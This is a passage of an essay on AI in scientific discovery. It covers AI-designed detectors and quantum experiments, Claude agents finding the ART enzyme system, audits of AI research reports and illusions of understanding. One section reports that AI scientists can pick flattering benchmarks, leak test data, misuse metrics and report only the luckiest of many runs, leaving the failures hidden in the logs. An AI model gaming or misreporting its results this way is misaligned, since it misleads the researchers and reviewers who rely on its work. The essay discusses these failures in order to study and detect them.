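No one has built any of these detectors. Caltech Experimental Gravity suggests testing the key physics of one design with a small prototype in its laboratory. Most of the designs would fit within LIGO's existing sites, but some would need two lasers synchronized more precisely than current technology may allow.

The simulations are also incomplete. The main search ignored the heat-driven jitter of mirror coatings, and when the physicists calculated it for their simplified designs, those with short cavities were unacceptably noisy. They lengthened the cavities to at least five metres, which spreads the light over a larger area of each mirror, and optimised again. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to reach its full advantage at low frequencies. Control systems and several other sources of noise remain to be studied.

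Engineers who know that a design depends on ten-gram mirrors moving freely can predict which effects left out of the simulation might ruin it. If they don't know why a design works, they can only add each effect to the simulator and see what happens.

Explanations may also fall further behind the designs as searches get faster. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. Their program designs detectors with the network, checks them with the simulator, and trains the network further on the results. It finds good designs much faster than direct search, but people still have to explain them.

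At least one of Krenn's smaller designs works in the laboratory. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so neither has a complete description of its own. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a program called PyTheus to search for the best way to do this, and it returned a simpler setup that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn was convinced it was a mistake. A mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing reported building it successfully.

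### Three roles for AI in understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new. They took their standard for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. By that standard, neither an oracle that always predicted correctly nor an accurate predictor of protein shapes such as AlphaFold would be enough for understanding.

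They distinguish three roles. As a **computational microscope**, a computer shows people something no experiment can yet reveal. For example, simulations of the virus behind COVID-19 revealed previously unknown functions of the sugars that coat its spike protein, and biologists drew general lessons from the simulations. (The safety proposal called "microscope AI" is a different idea, in which people study the inside of a trained model.)

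A computer acts as a **source of inspiration** when it produces a surprising solution and people work out the idea behind it. Urania has been used this way, as has Krenn's first program, MELVIN. When Krenn was a student in Vienna, his group could not find a setup for a quantum experiment they wanted to do. He wrote the program in a few hours, left it running overnight and found a solution the next morning, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn describes another surprise. He had given the program two crystals that each produce pairs of photons, and expected one pair from each, but one of its designs produced more entanglement than seemed possible.

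Krenn and his colleagues eventually identified the trick, which they called entanglement by path identity. If photons from different crystals leave along the same path, no measurement can show which crystal they came from, and the possible origins combine into one entangled state. "When we understood what was going on, we were immediately able to generalize", Krenn told Scientific American. The idea also let them draw experiments as networks of points and lines, and a later program, THESEUS, searched for these networks directly. Physicists could understand THESEUS's designs almost at once, whereas MELVIN's had taken days or weeks.

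An **agent of understanding** would grasp new ideas itself. The 2022 survey found no examples. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues suggest that a machine would qualify if it could transfer its understanding to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately in various contexts. If the referee cannot detect a difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory.

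An advantage of the test is that a machine can pass it only if a person also ends up understanding. Urania would fail because it can't explain anything. Newer language models can answer questions about their own proofs, as OpenAI's Astra did for Dana Moshkovitz, though no referee examined the two of them afterwards. A harder problem is that an idea might be too difficult for any human student. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues believe that a machine with real understanding could always teach any idea it understood. They give little argument for this, and Chiang's baffling metahumans are a fictional counterexample.

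### Programs that solve a whole family of problems

Even a readable design solves only one problem. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at a more general solution. The method, called "meta-design", trains a language model to write a short Python program that produces the right experiment for every problem in a family.

They compare it to drawing polygons. Instructions for drawing a seven-sided figure solve one problem. A program that draws a side, turns by 360/*N* degrees, and repeats *N* times solves the problem for every *N*. The program is also easier to learn from because it separates what repeats from what changes with *N*, while a single drawing does not show which of its features matter. Similarly, a physicist can see from a loop in the code which group of photon sources the experiment repeats as it grows.

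Calculating what an experiment produces is much easier than finding an experiment that produces a desired result, and the training relies on this difference. The researchers generated 56 million random programs, ran each for the three smallest sizes, and simulated the resulting experiments to get the quantum states they produce. The model then learned to predict the program from its three states.

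They tested it on 20 families of states that interest physicists, with these results:

| Outcome | Families |
|---|---|
| Program kept working beyond the three examples | 6 |
| Program matched the three examples, then went wrong | 6 |
| Program matched only the first one or two examples | 8 |

Physicists already had general constructions for four of the six successes, but the other two were new. One of these produces states in which no two neighbouring particles are both "up". This pattern was familiar from experiments with atoms, but no one had known a general way to build it with photons. The researchers ran the programs only for the five smallest sizes, so the tests do not prove that the constructions work for every size. But a person who can read the loop can try to prove that they do, which would be impossible with a list of separate designs.

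In the six partial failures, the model found a rule that fitted the three examples but was not the one the physicists had in mind. Three examples never determine a pattern, since 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 (doubling) or with 7 (adding one more each time). In one case, the model's experiments also included crystals that contributed nothing, so even readable code needed some cleaning up. For the eight families where it did worse, the researchers do not know whether the problem was too hard for the model or whether no general construction exists with the photons they allowed.

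*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 (Gragera Garcés, *Meta-design*, 2026). According to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), the approach leads to faster and better understanding. The examples make this plausible, but the 2024 paper did not test whether physicists learn faster from a program than from a single design. Arlt and colleagues expect meta-design to work for gravitational wave detectors too. Someone would first have to find a suitable family of detectors, because detectors don't come in a natural series of sizes as polygons and groups of photons do.

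## Biology research carried out by AI agents

AI agents can now propose biological findings much faster than laboratories can test them. Biologists have to test these findings with experiments, which need people, equipment and time. Physicists could test Urania's detector designs in a simulator built on well-established physics, but biologists have no such simulator for a virus infecting a cell, and no proof assistant can certify a claim about what an enzyme does.

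### An enzyme system found by 950 agents

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents this as an early result from a research group with its own laboratory, formed that spring to look for uncharacterised proteins in DNA databases. Several tools of modern biology began as oddities noticed in microbes, and the company wanted to know whether AI could find such oddities systematically.

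The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the enzyme's gene occurs with a partner gene and a long array in which a stretch of DNA repeats at regular intervals. Anthropic named the enzyme "array-associated reverse transcriptases", or ART. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the company's claim to novelty rests on the array and the partner gene.

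The array attracted attention because it resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores fragments of viral DNA between its repeats. The bacterium copies these fragments into short RNA guides, and proteins made by nearby *cas* genes use the guides to find and cut matching DNA. ART arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a repeat, but no *cas* genes accompany them. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That makes ART worth studying, but it isn't evidence that ART does any of these things.

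### What the agents did and what people did

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. According to Constantin, the agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

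The discovery of ART began with a side investigation. While examining the raw DNA around an unusual enzyme, an agent noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye". Before reporting it, the agent counted the copies and looked for similar arrays in known systems and published papers.

Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Anthropic's announcement limits the human role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the company's technical report, which describes a search that ran without people and a later phase in which the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". People also chose the question and the database, and presumably picked ART out of the 19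 reports.

Jedlička (2026) observes in *Quo Vadis?* that with the most autonomous systems, a scientist can be left only to set the objective, prompt the AI and supervise it. The first phase fits that description well, but the second looks more like a research group in which senior members decide what to analyse and someone else does the programming.

### What the laboratory tests established

Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the array is copied into distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus that makes so much RNA from the array probably benefits from it, but nobody knows how.

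| Question about ART | Answer in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does a repeat array lie beside the enzyme's gene? | Yes, the DNA sequences show it |
| Do phages copy the array into RNA? | Yes, into distinct short RNAs |
| Is the enzyme active? | Not shown |
| Does the enzyme act on those RNAs? | Not shown |
| What does the system do for the phage? | Unknown |
| Can it edit genes? | No evidence that it can |

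Anyone with the sequences can easily check the first answer by looking for the repeats. Checking the second requires running an experiment or using data from someone else's. The remaining questions are about the mechanism, and no one can answer them from the sequences alone.

CRISPR's history shows how long this can take. Researchers in Japan described its repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show that the arrays protect bacteria until 2007. In those experiments, bacteria became resistant to a phage when scientists inserted a matching fragment into the array, and lost that resistance when the fragment was removed. Programmable cutting of DNA followed in 2012. For ART, a comparable experiment would disable the enzyme or delete the array and measure whether the phage still reproduces normally. Even a clear result would show only that the enzyme or array matters, and further experiments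 would be needed to show how.

ART therefore differs from the machine-written proofs. The Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis contained a complete argument that people could not yet follow, whereas neither the agents nor the scientists have an explanation for ART. The array's existence is close to verified, but understanding it will require new experiments as well as better writing.

### Whether the agents made a discovery

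Some biologists thought Anthropic had announced a discovery too early. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats is often easy, and that it becomes a real discovery only when someone works out what the system does. He wanted AI companies to set a high bar now so that people would appreciate it when an AI did find a fundamentally new mechanism.

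Others objected that people in the field already knew about the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in unusually large phages in 2022, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year, but they had published nothing. According to Bot Mutiny, Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told *The New York Times* that many researchers knew about these systems.

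Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it is more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

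Beyond the question of who was first, the article in MIT Technology Review argues that new knowledge usually emerges from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, while AI companies present their systems as discoverers instead of as tools like microscopes. On this view, ART came out of a long communal process in which earlier biologists identified the enzyme, others built the databases, and CRISPR research showed that repeats beside an enzyme are worth investigating. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

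According to the company, nobody told the agents to look for repeats. They received a broad brief, chose which leads to pursue, and recognised that one pattern was unusual. A doctoral student who did the same would get credit, despite also relying on other people's databases and ideas. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance for this reason. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London also told reporters that the shift was real, but added that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

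Both sides can be right because they describe different parts of the work. The agents seem to have noticed the array with little help. But a community discovers something in the fuller sense when its members can say what it is and build on it, and nobody can yet do that for ART. In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants agents to collaborate with people at every step, which is closer to the communal view of discovery than the announcement's headline is.

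The dispute also affects how well the finding is supported. If Mestre's team found the repeats independently, Anthropic's claim to novelty is weaker, but two groups have separately observed the pattern. If Claude had learned of the repeats from his team, the two observations would not be independent and would be weaker evidence. An agent's literature search could not have settled whether the finding was new, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished.

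### How often AI research reports are right

A single celebrated result is weak evidence of how reliable AI research is in general. Some tasks, though, have a clear physical test. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that outside evaluators, including the company Adaptyv Bio, tested the designs in the laboratory. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude beat human experts on some of the targets. Evaluators can test whether a binder attaches without knowing how Claude arrived at the design.

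Research reports are harder to grade because they mix calculations, citations and interpretations. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues tried to grade them in *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025). Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an open-ended goal and works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature, and they share results through a record that the system updates as it runs. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper.

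For the audit, scientists judged whether each of 102 statements from three reports was accurate. The researchers sorted the statements by the kind of support each needed.

| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining several findings | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

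Kosmos was thus much better at calculating and citing than at interpreting its results. The audit checked only 19 interpretations, however, and with 11 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The audit also came from the system's developers and covered only three reports. Models have improved a great deal since, so newer systems probably make fewer mistakes in code and citations. It is less clear how much their interpretations have improved, and these matter most for understanding.

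The average of 79.4% also gives every statement the same weight. A report with twenty correct calculations and one wrong conclusion would score 95%, but a reader who remembered only the conclusion would believe something false. An error in a detail that nothing else depends on would lower the score just as much but do little harm.

### Chains of uncertain statements

Suppose a conclusion needs five statements to be true, and each is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is fully supported with probability

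0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A report can therefore be mostly accurate, sentence by sentence, while its main conclusion has only a one-in-three chance of resting on sound support. (The conclusion might still happen to be true for other reasons.)

The Kosmos figures allow a slightly more realistic version. If a conclusion depends on three data analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, multiplying the audited rates gives a probability of about 30% that all five are correct. Confirming the interpretation alone would raise this to 51%, while confirming the other four statements instead would raise it to 58%. Checking the interpretation, which is the weakest statement, therefore raises the probability almost as much as checking the other four, though it probably also takes more expertise.

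Errors in research are rarely independent. Anthropic's *agents in biology* lists mistakes that are easy to make with biological databases, such as treating a partial genome as complete or confusing the names of a virus's segments. If an agent makes such a mistake at the start, every later analysis of the same data may be wrong in the same way.

Suppose again that each of the five statements is right 80% of the time, but with a 10% chance that one faulty file makes all five wrong. The other errors remain independent. The chance that all five statements are right is then about 50%, higher than before, because the errors tend to occur together in the same reports. If all the errors came from shared faults, that chance would be 80%.

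Shared errors are harmful when researchers rely on several lines of evidence to support one another. If any one of five independent lines would be enough to support a conclusion, the conclusion lacks support only when all five fail, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. If all five depend on the same file, and that file has a 10% chance of being faulty, they all fail in at least one case in ten. Five analyses that agree then provide little more assurance than one, unless somebody has checked the file.

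The same problem affects AI review. If 20% of an agent's statements are wrong, and a reviewing agent passes every true statement but misses a fifth of the false ones, about 5% of the statements that pass will be wrong. If the reviewer shares most of the first agent's blind spots and misses four-fifths of the false ones, the figure is about 17%, which is little better than having no review. In Anthropic's search, the agents that did the tasks and the agents that reviewed them all ran the same model, Claude Mythos 5. Such reviews are still useful because a fresh look often catches slips, but using the same model makes shared mistakes more likely.

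In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) favour developing AI scientists, and describe teams in which separate agents propose ideas, criticise them, test them against data and coordinate the work. But they warn that, across science, when many research groups query the same models, their methods become less diverse. Two laboratories could then appear to replicate each other's analysis while repeating one model's error. Laboratory experiments are valuable partly because their errors have different causes from those of a language model.

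### What a checker needs to see

Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah examined how such errors stay hidden in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Their controlled experiments looked for four failures:

- **Inappropriate choice of benchmarks**, such as testing a method only on datasets where it is likely to do well.
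- **Data leakage**, in which information from the test data influences the method that the test is supposed to judge.
- **Misuse of metrics**, such as choosing a measure of success that flatters the result.
- **Selection after the fact**, which means running many versions and reporting the one that happened to score best on the test.

They found several of these failures, of varying severity. A finished paper can hide all four. Selection after the fact is especially hard to detect because the reported experiment may be reproducible. If a system tries 20 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A reader who sees only that one has no reason to doubt it, because the other 19 appear only in the system's logs.

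Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah compared how well failures could be detected from the final paper alone and from the paper together with the logs and code. The failures were far easier to find with the logs and code, and the researchers recommended that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research. Their experiments concerned machine learning, but the same failures can occur when agents analyse gene activity or patient records.

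A person checking a biology report written by AI agents needs the original data, with a record of where each file came from and what the agents removed. They also need the code used to calculate each number, logs that include the analyses the agents abandoned, and citations that point to the passage supporting each claim. Finally, they need to know which statements depend on which others, to see where one mistake would undermine several conclusions. Kosmos provides part of this by linking its statements to code and papers.

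These records are most useful for finding mistakes in procedure. A reader can learn from a log that an agent ran 20 tests, but not that the phage uses its short RNAs for a purpose nobody has considered. To challenge an interpretation, someone has to know the biology well enough to think of an alternative and design an experiment that would distinguish the two. This is the second ability Heidari and Mohseni describe, and it is most needed for interpretation because the Kosmos audit suggests that the AI is least reliable there.

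### The cost of generating and checking reports

Edison Scientific launched Kosmos at $200 a run. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one long run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research, although such estimates are subjective. Reading all 42,000 lines of code from a run would take 140 hours and cost $14,000, or 70 times the price of the run, assuming a reader covers 300 lines an hour and is paid $100 an hour. Checking the 1,500 papers would cost more. In practice, a checker would start with the main conclusion and trace back only the statements it depends on, which costs much less if the report records those links.

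AI can also reduce the time people spend on routine analysis. The Next Web describes a chemistry task in which Claude produced a report in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only about 30 minutes to an hour per sample, so the difference in labour is smaller than the difference in turnaround time.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Anthropic says that designing a binder once took months for each target, and that validating designs in the laboratory still takes weeks. The search that found ART took less than a day and produced 19 reports. If one team needed four weeks for even a basic test of each report (an invented figure), testing them all one at a time would take almost a year and a half. In that time, the agents could repeat the search hundreds of times. The reports would accumulate like the unread proofs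 in mathematics, but most of them would be unverified as well as unexplained.

Jimenez and colleagues warn that journals already receive manuscripts faster than referees can evaluate them. False results can then enter the literature, where other researchers reuse them and developers train new models on them. A wrong claim becomes harder to correct at each step, because someone has to find everything that was built on it.

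Automated laboratories may eventually lower the cost of testing. Jedlička describes systems that combine AI with robots that can handle equipment and run experiments. Amodei has said Claude may one day operate laboratory equipment, though Anthropic was not doing this in September. Robots could test all 19 reports in parallel and repeat each experiment many times. But cheaper experiments would mainly help with questions that are already precise, such as whether the enzyme is active. Explaining what ART does for a phage will also require a hypothesis worth testing and people who can tell whether the results support it.

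## Messeri and Crockett's illusions of understanding

In most cases so far, people knew what they did not understand. Levent Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered the mathematics behind his own proof, and nobody claims to know what ART does for a phage. But a gap in understanding can also go unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argued that scientists who trust AI tools can come to believe they understand the world better than they do. The paper, published in *Nature* by the Yale anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett, warned of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

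### Four visions of AI in science

Messeri and Crockett reviewed recent publications from across the sciences about how AI could improve research. They included papers that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" or named a method such as machine learning. They wanted to know what scientists hoped AI would do, so their review does not show how many scientists share these hopes or how well the tools work. They sorted the hopes into four "visions".

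| Vision | Stage of research | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Choosing a question | There are too many papers to read | A tool summarises a field and suggests hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Collecting data | Data are slow or expensive to collect | ChatGPT takes the place of volunteers in a psychology experiment |
| Quant | Analysing data | Datasets are too large and complex for people | A model labels the types of cell in a biological dataset |
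| Arbiter | Judging finished work | Reviewers are overworked and biased | A model predicts whether a published result will replicate |

*Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview with both researchers, gives an example of a Surrogate. In a study of obedience that began in 1961, people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an authority figure told them to. Computer scientists simulated the experiment with ChatGPT, and 75% of the simulated participants gave shocks of 300 volts or more, much as people had. Messeri said that she and Crockett decided to write their paper when they saw claims that language models could replace human subjects. Crockett had also helped write a reply to a study that claimed to predict, from a paper's text alone, whether its findings would replicate.

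All four visions rest on the hope that AI will make scientists more productive and make science more objective by removing human bias. Adopting one vision also creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce large datasets that require Quants to analyse, and the extra papers that result require Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to summarise them.

### How trust leads to illusions

Every scientist relies on things that only colleagues understand. This works as long as people can tell whom to trust about what. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when a task seemed objective, when it required careful thought, when human bias would do harm, or when they were overloaded. In scientific research, all these conditions are often present. Enthusiasts also describe AI tools as superhuman partners, which encourages scientists to treat them as expert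 colleagues.

People who rely on experts can easily mistake the experts' understanding for their own. When Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people that scientists understood a phenomenon, those people rated their own understanding of it more highly, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Similarly, a scientist using a Quant that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may feel that they understand it, even though an accurate model can work quite differently from the process that produced the data. Messeri and Crockett call this mistake the **illusion of explanatory depth**, a term from psychology.

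The other two illusions affect whole fields. Messeri and Crockett fear that AI could create "monocultures" in science, similar to farms that grow a single crop efficiently but can lose the entire harvest to one disease. If AI makes some kinds of research much faster, scientists will do more of them. This has happened with earlier tools. When social scientists began running studies online, they came to use questionnaires, which are easy to put on a website, more often than direct measures of behaviour.

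In a *monoculture of knowing*, scientists mostly ask questions that suit AI, such as those they can answer by measuring and predicting. They neglect questions that depend on context or on people's own accounts of their experience. Because new findings keep arriving, scientists don't notice that they are asking a narrower range of questions. They then have an **illusion of exploratory breadth**, in which they mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all testable hypotheses.

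In a *monoculture of knowers*, AI tools replace people who have different backgrounds and training. Developers make dozens or even hundreds of choices about what data to include and how to train the model, and users rarely see these choices. Users who think the tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's, have an **illusion of objectivity**. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the period when most scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one. Their shared assumptions became visible only when a wider range of people became scientists.

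The illusions are harmful mainly because they hide the monocultures. Researchers can return to questions they know their field has neglected, but they have no reason to if they believe it has covered everything.

### Whether better tools would remove the risk

Messeri and Crockett wrote when language models often invented facts, but they say that more sophisticated models would not remove the risk and that more convincing ones might increase it. If an Oracle's summaries were always correct, readers would have less reason to read the papers themselves, and could still confuse reading a summary with understanding a field. Similarly, a reader can follow every line of a polished machine-written proof and miss the main idea.

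This seems right about explanatory depth. The other two illusions depend more on the limits of the tools. A tool that is always accurate will narrow a field only if it handles some questions better than others, and it can create an illusion of objectivity only if it reflects a particular point of view. Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems might counteract narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. Progress in AI could therefore strengthen the argument about depth but weaken the one about breadth.

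Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when scientists use AI for routine tasks or to write code they could have written themselves. But they add that even expert users can contribute to a monoculture, because their higher output encourages others to work in the same way.

### Experiments on explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people how well they understood ordinary objects, such as zippers, and then asked them to explain in detail how the objects worked. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people felt they knew until they had to explain, and then their confidence collapsed. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia usually notices at once, but people can feel they know how a zipper works without being able to say what the slider does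 to the teeth.

Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023) later found that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things, so part of the drop in confidence may be a general increase in humility. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports an experiment in which participants showed no illusion when the design included some procedures common in other studies, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how researchers ask the questions.

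In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated things than people who had not searched. The searchers seemed to confuse having access to information with knowing it. Messeri and Crockett cite this experiment as evidence that illusions of understanding also arise when people hand mental work over to machines.

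Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. On average they scored about three points higher than people normally do, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. According to WBUR (2026), those who knew more about AI tended to be more confident and to judge their performance less accurately. But this experiment measured whether people could estimate a score, and someone can trust a chatbot's answer too much without believing they could explain it.

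*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment closer to the original ones. In it, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Some first asked a version of ChatGPT for explanations, and the researchers concluded that this increased the illusion. People may also learn less from chatbots than from web searches. PsyPost reports that people who learned about a subject from ChatGPT ended up with shallower knowledge than those who used Google.

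Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared four chatbots. One answered questions in the usual way, and the other three made users think harder, for example by giving hints. Each of the 85 participants, mostly university students, used one chatbot to learn an academic concept and then solve a logic puzzle. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at an average of 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher scored their explanations at an average of 1.90 out of 3. They averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, and the group that received hints scored about 45% higher.

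The differences between the groups on the first task could be due to chance, but the advantage of hints on the puzzle was too large for that. Every group used AI, so the experiment shows that some chatbots teach better than others, but not that a chatbot is worse than a book. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites evidence that explainer videos, even accurate ones, also lead people to overestimate what they have understood.

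People who use AI do not always have an illusion of understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, to compare an AI agent that edited the student's code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so that students had to write the code themselves. Students with the agent produced a more accurate game, but did worse when they answered questions about their own code from memory. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. But these students also reported understanding their code less well. They preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy to use.

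Researchers who know that they don't understand a result can label it as unexplained, ask for help or study it further. Dana Moshkovitz did this when she questioned OpenAI's model about its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. People with an illusion of understanding will do none of these things. The students who preferred the agent show that people may also notice what they have lost and accept it for the sake of speed.

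Having people explain a subject to themselves before they consult AI may not reduce the illusion of understanding. *Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which engineering and computer science students learned how wind turbines work. Some read an 18-page document, some talked to an AI system, and some completed a short self-explanation task before talking to the AI. The researchers expected the task to reduce the illusion and improve learning, but instead found what they call in the title an "unexpected detrimental interaction".

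### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

Better evidence about narrowing comes from working scientists. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from the title and abstract which papers had used AI, and human experts confirmed that it was fairly accurate. It found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

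To measure the range of topics, they had another model turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took repeated samples of AI papers and of other papers. If the points in a sample are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ and their average is *c*, the "knowledge extent" of the sample is

KE = the largest of the distances ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖.

Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the most remote paper in a sample. Its median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers also clustered more around a few problems by a separate measure of how evenly papers were spread.

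Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work had used AI. This suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular topics without paying much attention to one another. The team tested several explanations for the clustering and found that AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's initial popularity and funding hardly mattered.

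Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI anyway. On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier.

These are correlations, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as ambition or resources. The career advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared people who had started from similar positions, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses AI use that authors did not mention. Most of the papers are about older kinds of machine learning, though early results for language models were similar.

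Even if the correlations reflect a causal effect, they do not show that science as a whole has narrowed. If AI papers clustered around a few topics while everyone else continued as before, science would still cover as many topics as ever. AI narrows science only if it draws scientists away from other topics. The career advantages make this plausible, but Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers and did not measure how many scientists had switched topics.

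AI can also widen research. In 2021, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists hundreds of thousands of new structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Because the structures were released to everyone at once, this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between scientists who chose to use AI and those who did not. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development.

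The two findings are compatible. Most AI methods need existing data, so they attract researchers to subjects that are already well studied. AlphaFold supplied new information about proteins that biologists knew little about. A tool may be more likely to narrow a field if it mainly uses existing data than if it mainly provides new data.

Narrowing may also have causes older than AI. James Evans, a co-author of the study of 41.3 million papers, argued in 2008 that electronic publishing was narrowing science. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page from his group at the University of Chicago, says that local incentives push scientists to improve on what they already know instead of looking for something new. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, also says the main obstacle is how science is organised. Scientists who are rewarded for frequent, well-cited papers will probably use AI to write more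 of them. AI could therefore make an old problem worse, but if Requarth is right, restricting AI would not solve it.

### Evidence on skill

Messeri and Crockett say less about skill, but their argument partly depends on it. They note that people who use AI outside their own field often lack the knowledge to tell when a result is too good to be true. If AI also prevents people from acquiring that knowledge, more scientists will fail to recognize such results in their own fields.

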